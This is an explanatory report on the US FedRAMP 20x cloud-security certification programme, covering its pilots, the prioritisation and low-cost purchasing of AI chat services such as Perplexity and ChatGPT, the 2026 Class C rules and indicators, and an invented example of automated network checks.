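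One of the changes failed. Before Phase 2, "far too many" prospective participants told FedRAMP that they had not read its other requirements. FedRAMP responded by adding a theme to the KSIs that pointed to each of those requirements, so that anyone working through the list would see them. By the end of the phase, it had concluded that this was confusing too, because the new entries told providers to follow other documents while the rest of the list described security outcomes.

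One of GSA's original goals was for companies to build on commercial assessments such as SOC 2, a report by an outside auditor that many business customers ask for. The pilots cast doubt on that goal, as FedRAMP found that no Phase 1 participant was interested in actively reusing such an assessment.

### Objections and FedRAMP's answers

Gerry Connolly, the Democratic congressman who wrote the FedRAMP Authorization Act, objected on the day of the launch that the administration had not consulted Congress. He demanded "clear assurance" that 20x would produce effective and rigorous security. FedRAMP responded by running the pilots in public and letting people look at the packages. It also declared success early. In June 2025, when it had received four complete submissions and certified no one, it announced after a panel discussion with participants that the message was "It works" (FedRAMP, 2025).

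Assessors valued working closely with FedRAMP, but in Phase 2 they did not know how deeply to test or how much of a service to cover. This gap was serious because two assessors could both pass the same service after one had checked every script and the other only a sample. Before the launch, MeriTalk had reported a similar worry among people familiar with the programme, who thought that assessors with more responsibility might reach their conclusions in slightly different ways. FedRAMP agreed that assessors needed more guidance. In May 2026, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult, it told them that their job was to verify the provider's information, not to certify it, but this did not settle how much testing was enough.

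GSA had promised that 20x would be cheaper, but the pilots produced no public figures to test this. FedRAMP's abandoned proposal to collect assessment prices might have supplied some. FedRAMP's findings suggest that some of the cost moved from writing to engineering. Providers had less to write, but FedRAMP acknowledged after Phase 1 that they had to "heavily engage engineering teams". That may well save money for a company that already manages its systems through code, though a company with older systems might have to rebuild them first.

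MeriTalk's sources also asked how FedRAMP could approve more services with a fraction of its former workforce. FedRAMP expected automation to make up much of the difference, and in August 2025 it won approval to add five early-career technologists from a federal fellowship programme. The doubt was reasonable, since half the Phase 1 packages were still waiting when the phase ended. FedRAMP partly acknowledged this by limiting entry to Phase 2. In September 2025 it called hiring and keeping qualified staff its "single biggest risk".

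Some people who commented on FedRAMP's drafts wanted a written answer to every comment and raised concerns about the usual 30-day comment period. FedRAMP refused to answer comments one by one, saying this would be a great burden and of little use, but agreed to explain how it had handled the main themes. It had earlier conceded that publishing policy in small, frequent pieces could confuse companies used to waiting years for a change. It said industry had nonetheless told it to keep working quickly and in public.

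Agencies were less prepared than providers. In a December 2025 letter to the FedRAMP Board, Waterman wrote that he had deliberately spent nine months concentrating on winning back industry's trust, and that FedRAMP now had to win back agencies' trust too. He said most agencies had not updated their security policies as the law required because FedRAMP had not given them a clear starting point. He promised sample policies, plain-language summaries and sessions for agency executives. The pilots had tested whether companies could produce the new evidence and whether FedRAMP could review it, but had barely tested whether an agency's security office could use it to make a decision.

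### What a pilot certification was worth

A pilot certification put a service on the FedRAMP Marketplace without a sponsor. An agency could use the package to decide whether to sign an ATO, as it could with a Rev5 package. This was a large gain for companies that had spent years looking for a sponsor. A Phase 1 certification also gave its holder priority for Phase 2.

The certification was provisional because FedRAMP was still writing the requirements. Phase 1 providers initially had 12 months to update their packages to the final 20x Low rules. FedRAMP did not finish those rules in time, so it instead gave the providers 12 months to adopt the Phase 2 standards, which were also pilot standards. For Phase 3, the stage after the pilots, FedRAMP said that the Consolidated Rules for 2026 would contain all 20x requirements and that it would begin taking applications under them between July and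 September 2026.

An agency that authorized a pilot service was therefore relying on evidence gathered under temporary rules, some of it possibly marked "partial", from a provider that would soon have to supply more. Companies had reason to play this down. FedRAMP lists pilot and full certifications separately, but Bonnie wrote that the 2026 rules had "formalized" the Moderate pilot's standard as Class C, which makes a pilot certification sound like a full one under an older name. The pilot certifications of OpenAI and Perplexity had the same provisional status as Secureframe's.

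## AI services in the pilots and Perplexity's entry

In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no FedRAMP certifications of their own. According to FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies*, they partly depended on Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud providers that had already passed the review. An agency that wanted ChatGPT or Claude directly from its maker had to authorize the service without a FedRAMP package to rely on. The 20x pilots let these companies produce a package without a sponsor, and FedRAMP prioritized some of the companies.

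### What priority required and what it gave

In a letter of 12 August 2025, the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, which represents agencies' technology heads, urged the FedRAMP Board to prioritize AI chat services. FedRAMP began doing so on 18 August. Federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia said the council was identifying the technology that agencies "need and want most", according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). The Biden administration had set up a similar scheme for emerging technologies, but it effectively ended when President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

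FedRAMP (2025) limited the priority to "conversational AI engines" that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a service had to:

- offer the account controls large organizations expect, including single sign-on, automated account management and permissions based on a person's role, as well as real-time analytics;
- keep customers' data separate, and keep anything a model learned from that data inside the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise;
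- show demand from at least five of the 24 major agencies, or have the CIO Council's recommendation;
- be on sale through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts;
- be able to meet the 20x pilot requirements within two months of acceptance.

These criteria favoured popular products from established companies. A small company with a secure product would have struggled to show demand from five major agencies. None of the criteria covered the accuracy of a service's answers.

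A company with priority got extra help from FedRAMP before submitting its package and could submit outside the pilot's normal window, with no deadline. Priority also made its product eligible for the Moderate pilot. After certification, FedRAMP and its Board would help encourage agencies to adopt the service, so FedRAMP would be promoting products it had just reviewed.

Even with priority, the company had to meet every submission requirement for the Phase 1 pilot, including having an independent assessor and providing evidence for the Key Security Indicators. Each agency still had to sign its own ATO. During the reviews, GSA considered sharing its ATO for ChatGPT Enterprise with other agencies so that they could start from its work.

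GSA (2025) acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects. This focus may have contributed to the Phase 1 backlog, although FedRAMP blamed the backlog on unexpected demand.

ChatGPT Enterprise became the first prioritized service in September 2025, with a plan to finish its Low certification by early November. Perplexity's enterprise platform followed in November.

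### Perplexity's products for government

Two months earlier, in September 2025, Perplexity had launched "Perplexity for Government", a free, more secure mode of its public service that needed no contract or subscription. According to Government Executive's *AI platform rolls out tools for federal networks with no data retention* (2025), the service identified federal networks automatically, and Perplexity promised not to store queries from them or use their data. Employees could also qualify with a federal email address, according to FedScoop's *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (2025). If Perplexity did not recognize an agency's network, officials there could send it the missing address ranges.

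Jerry Ma, a Perplexity vice president who had recently left the US Patent and Trademark Office, argued that federal workers were already exposing sensitive data through public AI tools, so a mode that kept no data would be an improvement. But Perplexity had no FedRAMP certification at the time, so agencies had no FedRAMP package they could use to check that promise.

Perplexity announced a subscription, Enterprise Pro for Government, on the same day as the free mode. Perplexity searches the live web, and a language model then writes an answer with citations. Users can choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity itself. An agency can also connect the service to its SharePoint, OneDrive and Outlook accounts, so an official asking about a new regulation could get an answer that draws on the agency's internal memos as well as the published text.

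### The agreement of 19 November 2025

GSA was already negotiating government-wide prices with technology companies under OneGov, an initiative it launched in April 2025. Perplexity first proposed charging $0.25 per agency for 15 months. On 19 November, GSA announced an agreement at that price for 18 months. If the term began with the announcement, it will end in May 2027.

Agencies would buy the subscription directly from Perplexity through the Multiple Award Schedule instead of through a reseller. GSA called this a first for a frontier AI platform and said buying direct would make prices more transparent and purchasing simpler. A place on the schedule was also one of the criteria for FedRAMP priority, and GSA announced Perplexity's priority status in the same press release.

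The agreement came before the certification. An agency could order the subscription for less than a dollar in December 2025, but it would have had to review the service's security itself or wait for FedRAMP to certify it.

### Cheap first years and the question of dependence

Perplexity's competitors had already agreed to similar prices. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and later that month GSA (2025) announced Google's Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency. Anthropic also offered a year of Claude for $1. Robles (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* that this price was per user, which would make it far more expensive for a large agency than the other offers.

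| Product | Introductory price | Original term | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year | No licence fee and 50% off usage from October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 (per user, according to Robles) | One year | A month's extension, then 40% off usage |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | "Through 2026" | Extensions, the latest in November 2026 |
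| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | 18 months | Original term still running |

Google's "through 2026" probably meant the fiscal year, because Robles reported in September that the offer would expire at the end of that month. Google extended it into November and then extended it again, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

GSA justified the low prices mainly by arguing that agencies could try a new technology before committing to a long purchase. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm, preferred short first terms because agencies were still learning about the tools, which were still changing. In May 2026, GSA official Birgit Smeltzer said agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people across government, according to FedScoop. When GSA announced its next OpenAI agreement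 that September, it put the savings from its AI deals at about $1.4 billion.

Both figures probably overstate the benefit. The first counts everyone with access to the tools, whether or not they used them. GSA did not explain how it calculated the second. If it compared the nominal fees with commercial prices, it counted savings on many licences that agencies would never have bought at full price.

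Critics objected that agencies would come to depend on the tools before knowing how much the tools would cost. Nicolas Chaillan's company Ask Sage, which sells AI tools to government, filed protests with the Government Accountability Office against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. In Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), Chaillan complained that there was "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five" and predicted that agencies would get locked in. As a competitor, he had an interest in stopping the deals. But ProPublica gave a similar warning after investigating Microsoft's offer of free security upgrades to federal customers, which it found had served Microsoft's commercial interests and made agencies more dependent on the company. In Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh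 future of AI* (2026), Smeltzer acknowledged that GSA also expected prices to rise eventually.

The first renewals partly support the concern. OpenAI replaced its flat fee with charges based on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so an agency's bill now grows as its staff use the service more. Anthropic made a similar change in October 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). OpenAI is also waiving a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). If OpenAI reinstated that fee when the agreement ends in December 2028, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $1.8 million a year in licence fees.

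Neither new agreement requires a minimum purchase, however, and an agency that dislikes one company's price can turn to several others. The larger obstacle to switching may be the work of retraining staff, reconnecting files and authorizing another service. A FedRAMP certification makes the new authorization easier. Perplexity's choice of models also helps a little, because an agency can change models without changing suppliers, although it would still depend on Perplexity for the search service and the connections to its files.

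### Perplexity's Low certification

On 31 December 2025, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) said the agency expected FedRAMP to complete the first three Low certifications for prioritized AI services in January. The Marketplace dates are close to that: 9 January 2026 for ChatGPT, 21 January for Google's service in FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing, and 1 February for Perplexity. Perplexity received its Low-level 20x Pilot certification about two and a half months after GSA announced Perplexity's priority status.

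Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) conflicts with these dates. In mid-February, it quoted an anonymous source as saying that all three companies were still "on the verge" of Low-level pilot approval. The source's information may have been out of date, or the Marketplace may show the date of an internal decision that FedRAMP made public later. The second explanation seems slightly more likely, since 1 February was a Sunday.

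Google Cloud tells agencies that Gemini's equivalent of Perplexity's Low certification covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity. By that standard, Perplexity's certification suited searches of the public web but gave agencies much less basis for connecting the service to staff email and internal files, a feature GSA had advertised in November.

In May 2026, FedRAMP's listing for Perplexity showed one authorization and no reuses. That authorization may have come from FedRAMP's own office, in which case the listing did not yet record any agency that had authorized the product for its own staff. In July, the Marketplace listed 28 authorizations from that office, including those for several companies from the pilots, such as Vanta and Meridian.

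The count is a poor measure of use, though. In November, FedRAMP said agencies were already using pilot-certified products widely but that it lacked the data to show this in the Marketplace, as Will reported. The missing data suggests many agencies had not sent FedRAMP their ATO letters as required. Perplexity may have had more federal users in May than its listing showed, but there is no public figure.

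### OpenAI's route to Moderate

OpenAI missed its target of early November 2025 for a Low certification by about two months. The autumn government shutdown probably explains much of the delay. OpenAI then entered the Moderate pilot. On 27 April 2026, it announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build OpenAI's models into their own software, had passed (OpenAI, 2026). The company said its engineers had implemented the Key Security Indicators, collected and validated evidence, and worked through several rounds of review.

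OpenAI's Moderate certification probably dates from between 6 March, when FedRAMP certified the Moderate pilot's first group, and 27 April. In November 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace listed ChatGPT with a Class C pilot certification "as of" 9 January, but that date almost certainly belongs to ChatGPT's Low certification and stayed on the listing when the class changed. A compliance table on OpenAI's website supports this, since it marks ChatGPT as having reached both Low and Moderate.

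The certification applies to a separate version of ChatGPT that, at least at first, lacked some commercial features, although OMB had wanted in 2024 to discourage separate government products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that the web version supports only chat mode. In April, the company said that agencies would soon get Codex, its cloud coding tool, and that it would keep adding features by notifying FedRAMP of significant changes.

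For agencies that wanted to use AI on their own documents, the higher certification level mattered more than the missing features. OpenAI advertised its certified products for work with agencies' internal data, while Perplexity was still certified only at Low. OpenAI kept that advantage for about six months, until Perplexity moved to a full Class C certification in October.

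## The 2026 rules and what Class C requires

FedRAMP published the Consolidated Rules for 2026 (CR26) on 24 June 2026, three months after the Moderate pilot ended. The next day, FedRAMP declared in *Propelling Change* (2026) that 20x was "no longer just a pilot" and gave the dates when companies could apply. Marketplace listings opened on 6 July, Class A applications on 3 August, and Class B and C applications on 31 August. By the end of July, FedRAMP had received nearly 30 listing requests.

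CR26 combined the requirements of the Moderate pilot's 11 standards and policies into a single ruleset, which Davis Wright Tremaine described as a first for FedRAMP. CR26 also specifies how binding each rule is. A provider has to meet a "MUST" rule and document how it does so. If the provider fails, FedRAMP can order corrective action or refuse certification. A provider can depart from a "SHOULD" rule for a good reason, as long as it weighs the consequences and documents its decision. A "MAY" rule is optional. The classes often share a rule and differ only in how binding it is, so a rule might be a recommendation for Class B and a requirement for Class C.

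FedRAMP promised a stable ruleset but has kept editing it. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) for the final rules records a dozen updates between 25 June and 1 December. Most fixed typos or unclear wording, but one in October changed what a Class C provider must show about its past results.

### The 46 indicators

In the pilots, most Key Security Indicators (KSIs) were instructions, such as one to "securely manage" the lifecycle of accounts. FedRAMP rewrote them for CR26 as statements, in this case that accounts "are securely managed". Because a statement can be true or false of a service at a given moment, a provider can test it repeatedly.

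FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators under ten themes.

| Theme | KSIs | Example of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity education | 1 | The provider keeps reviewing whether its security training works |
| Change management | 4 | The provider logs and monitors changes to the service |
| Cloud native architecture | 8 | The provider keeps checking that its systems limit network traffic |
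| Identity and access management | 6 | The provider locks or secures a privileged account after suspicious activity |
| Incident response | 3 | The provider searches past incidents for patterns it missed |
| Monitoring, logging and auditing | 5 | The provider keeps central logs that are hard to tamper with |
| Policy and inventory | 5 | The provider can generate a current inventory of its systems automatically |
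| Recovery planning | 4 | The provider keeps testing its ability to recover from an incident |
| Supply chain risk | 2 | The provider automatically monitors outside software for vulnerabilities |
| Service configuration | 8 | The provider encrypts or otherwise secures information |

About three-quarters of the indicators require the provider to do something "persistently", so a single check before the assessor arrives is not enough. But many of them only require the provider to keep reviewing something, such as the effectiveness of its programme for receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders. A provider could meet the literal wording of that indicator by reviewing the programme every month, even if each review found that it worked badly.

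Under each indicator, FedRAMP lists related controls from the NIST catalogue that Rev5 is based on. The indicator on executive support for security has none, while the one on limiting each user and device to the resources it needs has 52. The indicator on restricting network traffic had five in the August version of FedRAMP's *Cloud Native Architecture* (2026). It had 13 after FedRAMP expanded the mappings on 13 October, although the indicator's wording stayed the same.

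*Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a participant's report on the first pilot, described 20x as replacing the NIST controls with KSIs. That is accurate for the provider, which writes one short account of how it restricts network traffic instead of 13. An agency whose own security plan follows the NIST catalogue can still use the mapping as an index to find the KSIs relevant to a given control.

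Five indicators appear on FedRAMP's list in two versions, one of them beginning with "Optional". They concern:

- automatically enforcing the intended configuration of systems;
- limiting who can read logs;
- clearing up what remains after a change to the service;
- deleting an agency's unwanted data on request;
- checking that communications between machines are genuine and unaltered.

FedRAMP's list does not match the versions to classes, but the five indicators are probably optional for Class B and required for Class C. *Preventing Residual Risk*, a page on the unofficial reference site myctrl.tools, lists the indicator on cleaning up after changes as applying only at Moderate in the pilots. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification Rules Reference* also describes several indicators as specific to Class C. If this reading is right, no KSI is optional at Class C. For example,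 if an official pasted a confidential memo into a search service by mistake, a Class C provider would have to delete it promptly at the agency's request, including from backups where appropriate.

### Fewer indicators, but not fewer requirements

FedRAMP counted 60 indicators in the last pilot list, while AWS had counted 63. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) for the May preview of the rules, three changes reduced the number to 46. FedRAMP removed the experimental theme that had confused participants in the Moderate pilot, whose ten entries only pointed to FedRAMP's other requirements. It also merged four training indicators into one and dropped the separate indicator on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

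These changes did little to reduce what providers must do. The indicator on passwordless login now covers multifactor authentication, which must resist phishing wherever a provider still uses passwords. The ten deleted entries concerned matters such as reporting incidents, notifying agencies of significant changes and defining the scope of the assessment, all of which CR26 covers in ordinary rules. Two sets of rules now cover vulnerabilities, which previously had a single indicator pointing to a separate standard.

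FedRAMP warned readers of the preview that few indicators did not mean few rules. Elevate Consult counts 158 rules that apply to a Class C service, 25 of them specific to that class. The totals in a July version of FedRAMP's *20x Class C Ruleset Reference* (2026) add up to 188. The higher figure probably includes rules for other parties, since seven of the 16 rules on independent assessment are addressed to assessors. Elevate Consult's figure is therefore the better guide to a provider's workload, although FedRAMP has since removed at least one rule.

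### How the classes differ

The table compares the rules that most clearly separate the classes under 20x.

| Rule | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSIs to address | 7 | 46, five probably optional | 46 | 46 |
| Automated methods for each KSI | Optional | At least 1 recommended | At least 2 required | At least 4 required |
| Past results: June rule, deleted in October | Optional | Recommended | At least 6 months | At least 18 months |
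| Past results: remaining rule | Optional | Summaries for 30 days and up to a year recommended | The same summaries required, plus daily data for up to a year | More than Class C, with details left to the pilot |
| Recent assessment by a recognized assessor | Optional | Required | Required | Required |

Class A relies mainly on work done for other purposes. The provider must have completed an accepted assessment within the past 12 months, such as a SOC 2 Type II audit or a review by FedRAMP or GovRAMP, a similar scheme. It then explains how it addresses seven KSIs, including the one on network traffic. FedRAMP found little interest in reusing commercial audits during the first pilot, and Class A reintroduces the idea at a lower level of assurance.

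The largest technical change from Class B to Class C is that FedRAMP requires two automated methods instead of recommending one. These methods must keep verifying and validating the "accuracy and completeness" of each indicator, so the provider has to test whether its evidence covers the whole service as well as whether the result is good.

The June text contained two overlapping rules on past results. One required Class C providers to supply results for at least the past six months and Class D providers for at least the past 18 months. The July version of FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) contained the other, which required Class C providers to summarize each measurement over the past 30 days and again over up to a year, and to supply all the daily data for up to a year "where available". The two rules contradicted each other on Class B, where one recommended supplying past results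 and the other required it.

On 8 October, FedRAMP deleted the first rule as a duplicate and made past results a recommendation for Class B. It described the update as "typos and convenience only", but the deleted rule contained the only fixed minimum. A Class C provider with a year of records now has to share all of them, while one with two months has no six-month target.

The change probably matters less than it seems, because both versions made an exception for new applicants. If a service has not been collecting the measurements for long enough, the provider only needs to have the necessary mechanisms in place and agree to meet the requirement. A new Class C certification therefore does not prove that the service has passed its checks for six months. An agency that cares about the track record should check the date of the first result.

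### An invented example: restricting network traffic

The indicator on network traffic requires a provider to keep reviewing its systems to ensure they limit incoming and outgoing connections. Suppose a company called Larkfield runs a document search service on 40 servers and has 64 public internet addresses. Customers should be able to reach its web servers through one encrypted port, a numbered channel for a particular kind of connection. Nobody outside should be able to reach its databases, and no server should contact an outside address Larkfield has not approved.

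Larkfield writes two checks and runs both every hour.

The first check covers settings. A script retrieves the firewall rules for every server in Larkfield's inventory, compares them with an approved list, and returns "true" only if every rule matches. AWS describes this indicator as a strong candidate for automation through such settings.

The second check tests real connections. A machine outside Larkfield's network tries to connect to all 64 addresses on every port, while a program inside tries to reach an unapproved outside address. The check returns "true" only if every forbidden attempt fails. It does not use the firewall settings or the server inventory, so a mistake in either will not automatically make its result wrong.

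At 13:00, all 40 servers have the right settings and every forbidden connection fails, so both checks pass. At 13:20, an engineer investigating a fault starts a forty-first server by hand, leaves its remote-login port open to the internet, and forgets to add the server to the inventory. At 14:00, the first check examines the 40 servers in the inventory and passes again. The second check fails because it can connect to the new server.

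Larkfield's system then writes a record that other software can read. FedRAMP publishes a format for such data, but the field names here are invented and simplified.

```json
{
  "indicator": "KSI-CNA-RNT",
  "time": "2026-09-15T14:00:00Z",
  "checks": [
    {
      "method": "firewall settings",
      "servers_examined": 40,
      "violations": 0,
      "passed": true
    },
    {
      "method": "connection test",
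      "addresses_examined": 64,
      "violations": 1,
      "passed": false,
      "detail": "203.0.113.41 accepted a connection on port 22"
    }
  ],
  "indicator_met": false
}
```

The engineer shuts the server down at 16:30, and the 17:00 check passes. The connection test has failed three times out of 24 that day, a pass rate of 87.5%. Over 30 days with no other failures, it passes 717 times out of 720, or 99.6%. An agency that saw only the monthly summary might not notice the failures. With the daily data required for Class C, it could find the day they happened and ask Larkfield about them.

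FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses firewalls to explain the difference between verification and validation. A provider verifies a firewall by confirming that the documented rules are in place, and validates it by confirming that it blocks the traffic. Larkfield's first check is verification and its second is validation.

Class C requires two automated methods for each of 46 indicators, so a whole service needs at least 92. Class D would need 184. If the five indicators with an "Optional" version turned out to be optional at Class C as well, the Class C minimum would fall to 82. If each of the 92 methods ran only once a day, the provider would accumulate 33,580 results in a year.

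In practice, some certified services may have fewer than 92 meaningful checks, since some indicators, such as the one on executive support, still need a person's judgment. FedRAMP's rules are not entirely consistent about automation. They require two automated methods for every indicator at Class C, but elsewhere they let a provider document that "automation is not necessary" for a particular measure. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires checks only every three months for resources that are not machine-based, which presumably include written procedures.

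### Preparing and filing an application

A provider must get a listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace before it can apply for certification. The listing rules cover how agencies might use the product and whether the provider is making continuous progress. They also require the provider to show, within two years of its first listing, that it has scheduled an assessment for Class B, C or D. This deadline should stop companies from advertising an unfinished application indefinitely.

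The provider chooses the type, path and class and decides which systems belong in the assessment. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires it to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Larkfield would have to include its login system and the servers that process agencies' searches. It would also have to include records of who searched and when if exposing them could affect agencies. It could leave out an unconnected marketing website. An app that an agency installs and manages on its own devices is outside FedRAMP altogether, although Larkfield could put information about it in a clearly separate supplement.

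The provider must explain how information moves through everything in scope. For any outside service that could affect federal data, the provider must also describe how it uses the service, why it needs the service and how it reduces the risk. FedRAMP had spent three years trying to get comparable information about data flows from Microsoft for GCC High. CR26 makes this information a condition of certification, but the provider still decides what is "likely" to affect federal data. A mistake in that decision can exclude a system from every later check.

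The provider then writes its Security Decision Record, which replaces most of the old system security plan. FedRAMP's current *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires one version for people and one in JSON, the structured text format used in the Larkfield example. For each applicable rule, the provider explains how it follows the rule, or why it does not and what risk that creates for customers. A senior official must accept the reason for each departure from a rule. For each KSI, the provider explains what measures it takes, how often it repeats them and how it knows they work. A shorter document, the Certification Package Overview, describes the service as a whole.

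The JSON version has caused the most trouble, according to Schellman's *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026). Schellman assesses cloud companies for FedRAMP and sells related services, so it has an interest in making the process sound demanding, but it also sees many applications. It advises companies to work out what each requirement means in ordinary language, confirm that their systems can supply the required information, and only then automate the output. In July, FedRAMP added a tool to its website that checks whether a file follows the required format, but not whether its contents are true.

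When the record is ready, an independent assessor examines the service. That assessment must meet the three-month age limit, and the provider must have checked the whole package itself within the seven days before it applies. A company that wrote its package by hand would struggle to meet the seven-day limit, but one with working automation could regenerate most of the evidence overnight.

Finally, the provider fills in an application form and FedRAMP reviews the package. On the Program path, FedRAMP says it completes the official assessment. A provider moving from Class B to Class C goes through the process again because FedRAMP treats an upgrade as a new certification. FedRAMP expects the provider to meet all the Class C requirements before it applies.

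### What the assessor does

Under FedRAMP's guidance, an assessor examines the running service to determine whether the provider did what it documented and whether that produces the intended result. FedRAMP tells assessors not to rely on documentation or screenshots. For Larkfield, the assessor would read the code of both checks, watch them run, and compare the server inventory with the cloud platform's own list. The comparison might have revealed the forty-first server, or at least shown that the first check could miss one.

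Nick Rundhaug, who leads Schellman's federal practice, adds a third question about whether the provider has automated as much as it claims. If a company describes multifactor authentication as fully automated, its check must cover every way of logging in, such as the website, the mobile app and the private network that staff use. Rundhaug said most companies were still "partially automated" in September 2026. Their assessors have to explain in writing where the automation stops and whether its results are accurate.

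During the pilots, according to Schellman, FedRAMP returned packages that were less than about 70% automated and told the companies to improve them before resubmitting. This may help explain why every review that FedRAMP completed in the first pilot ended in a certification. CR26 has no 70% threshold, but its requirement of two automated methods per indicator at Class C is stricter on paper.

The assessor also examines every other FedRAMP rule that applies to the service. FedRAMP acknowledges that this adds considerable work, but expects most rules to take little time. The assessor writes a summary for each requirement and one for the whole assessment, including any failures and disputes. The provider includes these summaries in its package. FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment plan or report.

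### Objections to automated evidence

FedRAMP lets each provider choose how to measure its own security. Larkfield, for example, decides what "appropriately" limited traffic means for its service and how to test it. One objection is that another company could choose easier checks and report a better pass rate. FedRAMP relies on the assessor to examine both the security feature and the system that measures it. The provider must also explain its choices in the Security Decision Record, where an agency can read them.

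Giving providers this freedom makes sense because cloud services differ so much that a fixed test might suit one and be meaningless for another. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 20x Assessment* also argues that Rev5 offered one approved way to meet each control and that reviewers' unwritten preferences influenced what they accepted. But the freedom makes pass rates almost useless for comparing services. An agency choosing between two products would have to compare the checks themselves, which few purchasing officials can do.

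FedRAMP could narrow the problem by requiring independent methods. The Class C rule requires two automated methods for each indicator, but they don't have to be independent. Larkfield could have written a second script that read the same firewall settings through a different tool. That would arguably have met the minimum, and both scripts would have missed the new server. A careful assessor should object that the two scripts do not demonstrate the outcome. However, assessors in the Moderate pilot were unsure how deeply to test, and the rules still leave much of that to assessors' judgment. For instance, providers may test a representative sample if they explain why.

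A second objection is that a service can pass all its checks and still have a serious flaw. CR26 partly addresses this by requiring validation as well as verification, and by including an indicator on automatic inventories. If Larkfield had generated its inventory from the cloud platform instead of listing servers by hand, the forty-first server would have appeared within the hour, and the first check would have caught its open port. FedRAMP also recommends that providers apply every KSI to every part of the service within the assessment scope, but this is a "SHOULD", so a provider may leave gaps if it documents its reasons.

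These two checks will miss some flaws however well Larkfield writes them. An intruder with a stolen password, for example, would come in through the approved port, and neither result would change. Other indicators, such as those on login methods, limited access and log review, are supposed to catch that. All 92 methods might miss a new flaw in the search software. Automated checks are best at confirming that known protections are still in place. That is useful because companies often create security problems by changing something that was right.

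Providers may also start working to improve their scores rather than their security. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports critics' warning that providers could race to satisfy automation and reporting requirements without materially improving security. The warning concerns FedRAMP's new vulnerability rules, but it applies equally to KSIs. A company with a failing check can repair the service or make the check less sensitive, and changing the check is often quicker. An assessor who reads the code once a year may notice a weakened test, but an agency that sees only the results between assessments probably will not.

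FedRAMP's weakest answer is to the third objection, that providers pay their assessors. CR26 does forbid a provider from changing the meaning of an assessor's findings when adding them to the package, and the assessor must confirm that it has not. Disputes must also appear in the summary, which is an improvement on the Microsoft case, where the assessors reportedly voiced their doubts only in private. On the Program path, FedRAMP makes the final decision, so a favourable assessor cannot guarantee certification.

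But the firm that writes the criticism still wants to be hired again next year. The new rules may bring it closer to its client, since they allow assessors to suggest improvements during the assessment unless doing so would compromise their objectivity. FedRAMP argues that collaboration does not weaken independence as long as assessors keep enough distance to challenge the provider. Whether they do depends on the individual assessor, and an outsider cannot easily check.

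FedRAMP could avoid the conflict by assessing services itself. CR26 permits this only for services that FedRAMP has explicitly prioritized, and FedRAMP calls such assessments "extremely rare". Perplexity had priority status but used a private firm.

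## The certification of October and November 2026

FedRAMP opened applications for full Class C certification under 20x on 31 August 2026. Perplexity's certification dates from 28 October, 58 days later. FedRAMP (2026) announced it on its blog on 2 November, and 360 Advanced (2026) issued a press release that afternoon. EconoTimes reported the new Marketplace listing about an hour later, and Will's article followed on 3 November.

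Anna Fitzgerald (2026) of Secureframe, the compliance company that took part in the pilots, dates the certification to 29 October in *FedRAMP 20x*. EconoTimes's date of 28 October is more reliable because it came from the Marketplace. Fitzgerald may have used the date of an early announcement, since Will mentioned several "over the past week".

### How long the review took

Perplexity's submission date is unknown, so the length of FedRAMP's review is too. If the company waited for applications to open on 31 August, the review took at most 58 days. It may have taken five weeks or less if Perplexity applied in late September. During the pilots, FedRAMP let prioritized AI services submit outside the normal window, but there is no sign that it did so for Perplexity.

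FedRAMP's rules narrow down when 360 Advanced finished its assessment. An application on 31 August required an assessment completed after the end of May. The final rules came out on 24 June, so an assessment against all of them probably ended between then and late October. Perplexity could not have reused the assessment from its Low-level pilot unchanged. It was about seven months old when applications opened, recent enough for an assessor to update, but it had covered fewer requirements.

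Even 58 days would fit GSA's original promise of "authorization in weeks", if GSA meant only the review. The whole route took a little over eleven months, from the announcement of Perplexity's priority status on 19 November 2025 (GSA, 2025) to full Class C certification, with the pilot certification in between. That is still shorter than the two to three years newcomers could expect under the old process. But Perplexity had extra help from FedRAMP, so other companies may not be as quick.

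The only other full 20x certifications so far are in Class A. FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* lists 3 August as the opening date for Class A applications. According to Fitzgerald, FedRAMP granted the first certification 22 days later, on 25 August. Class A providers rely mostly on an audit they have already completed, so FedRAMP has less new evidence to read.

### What FedRAMP certified

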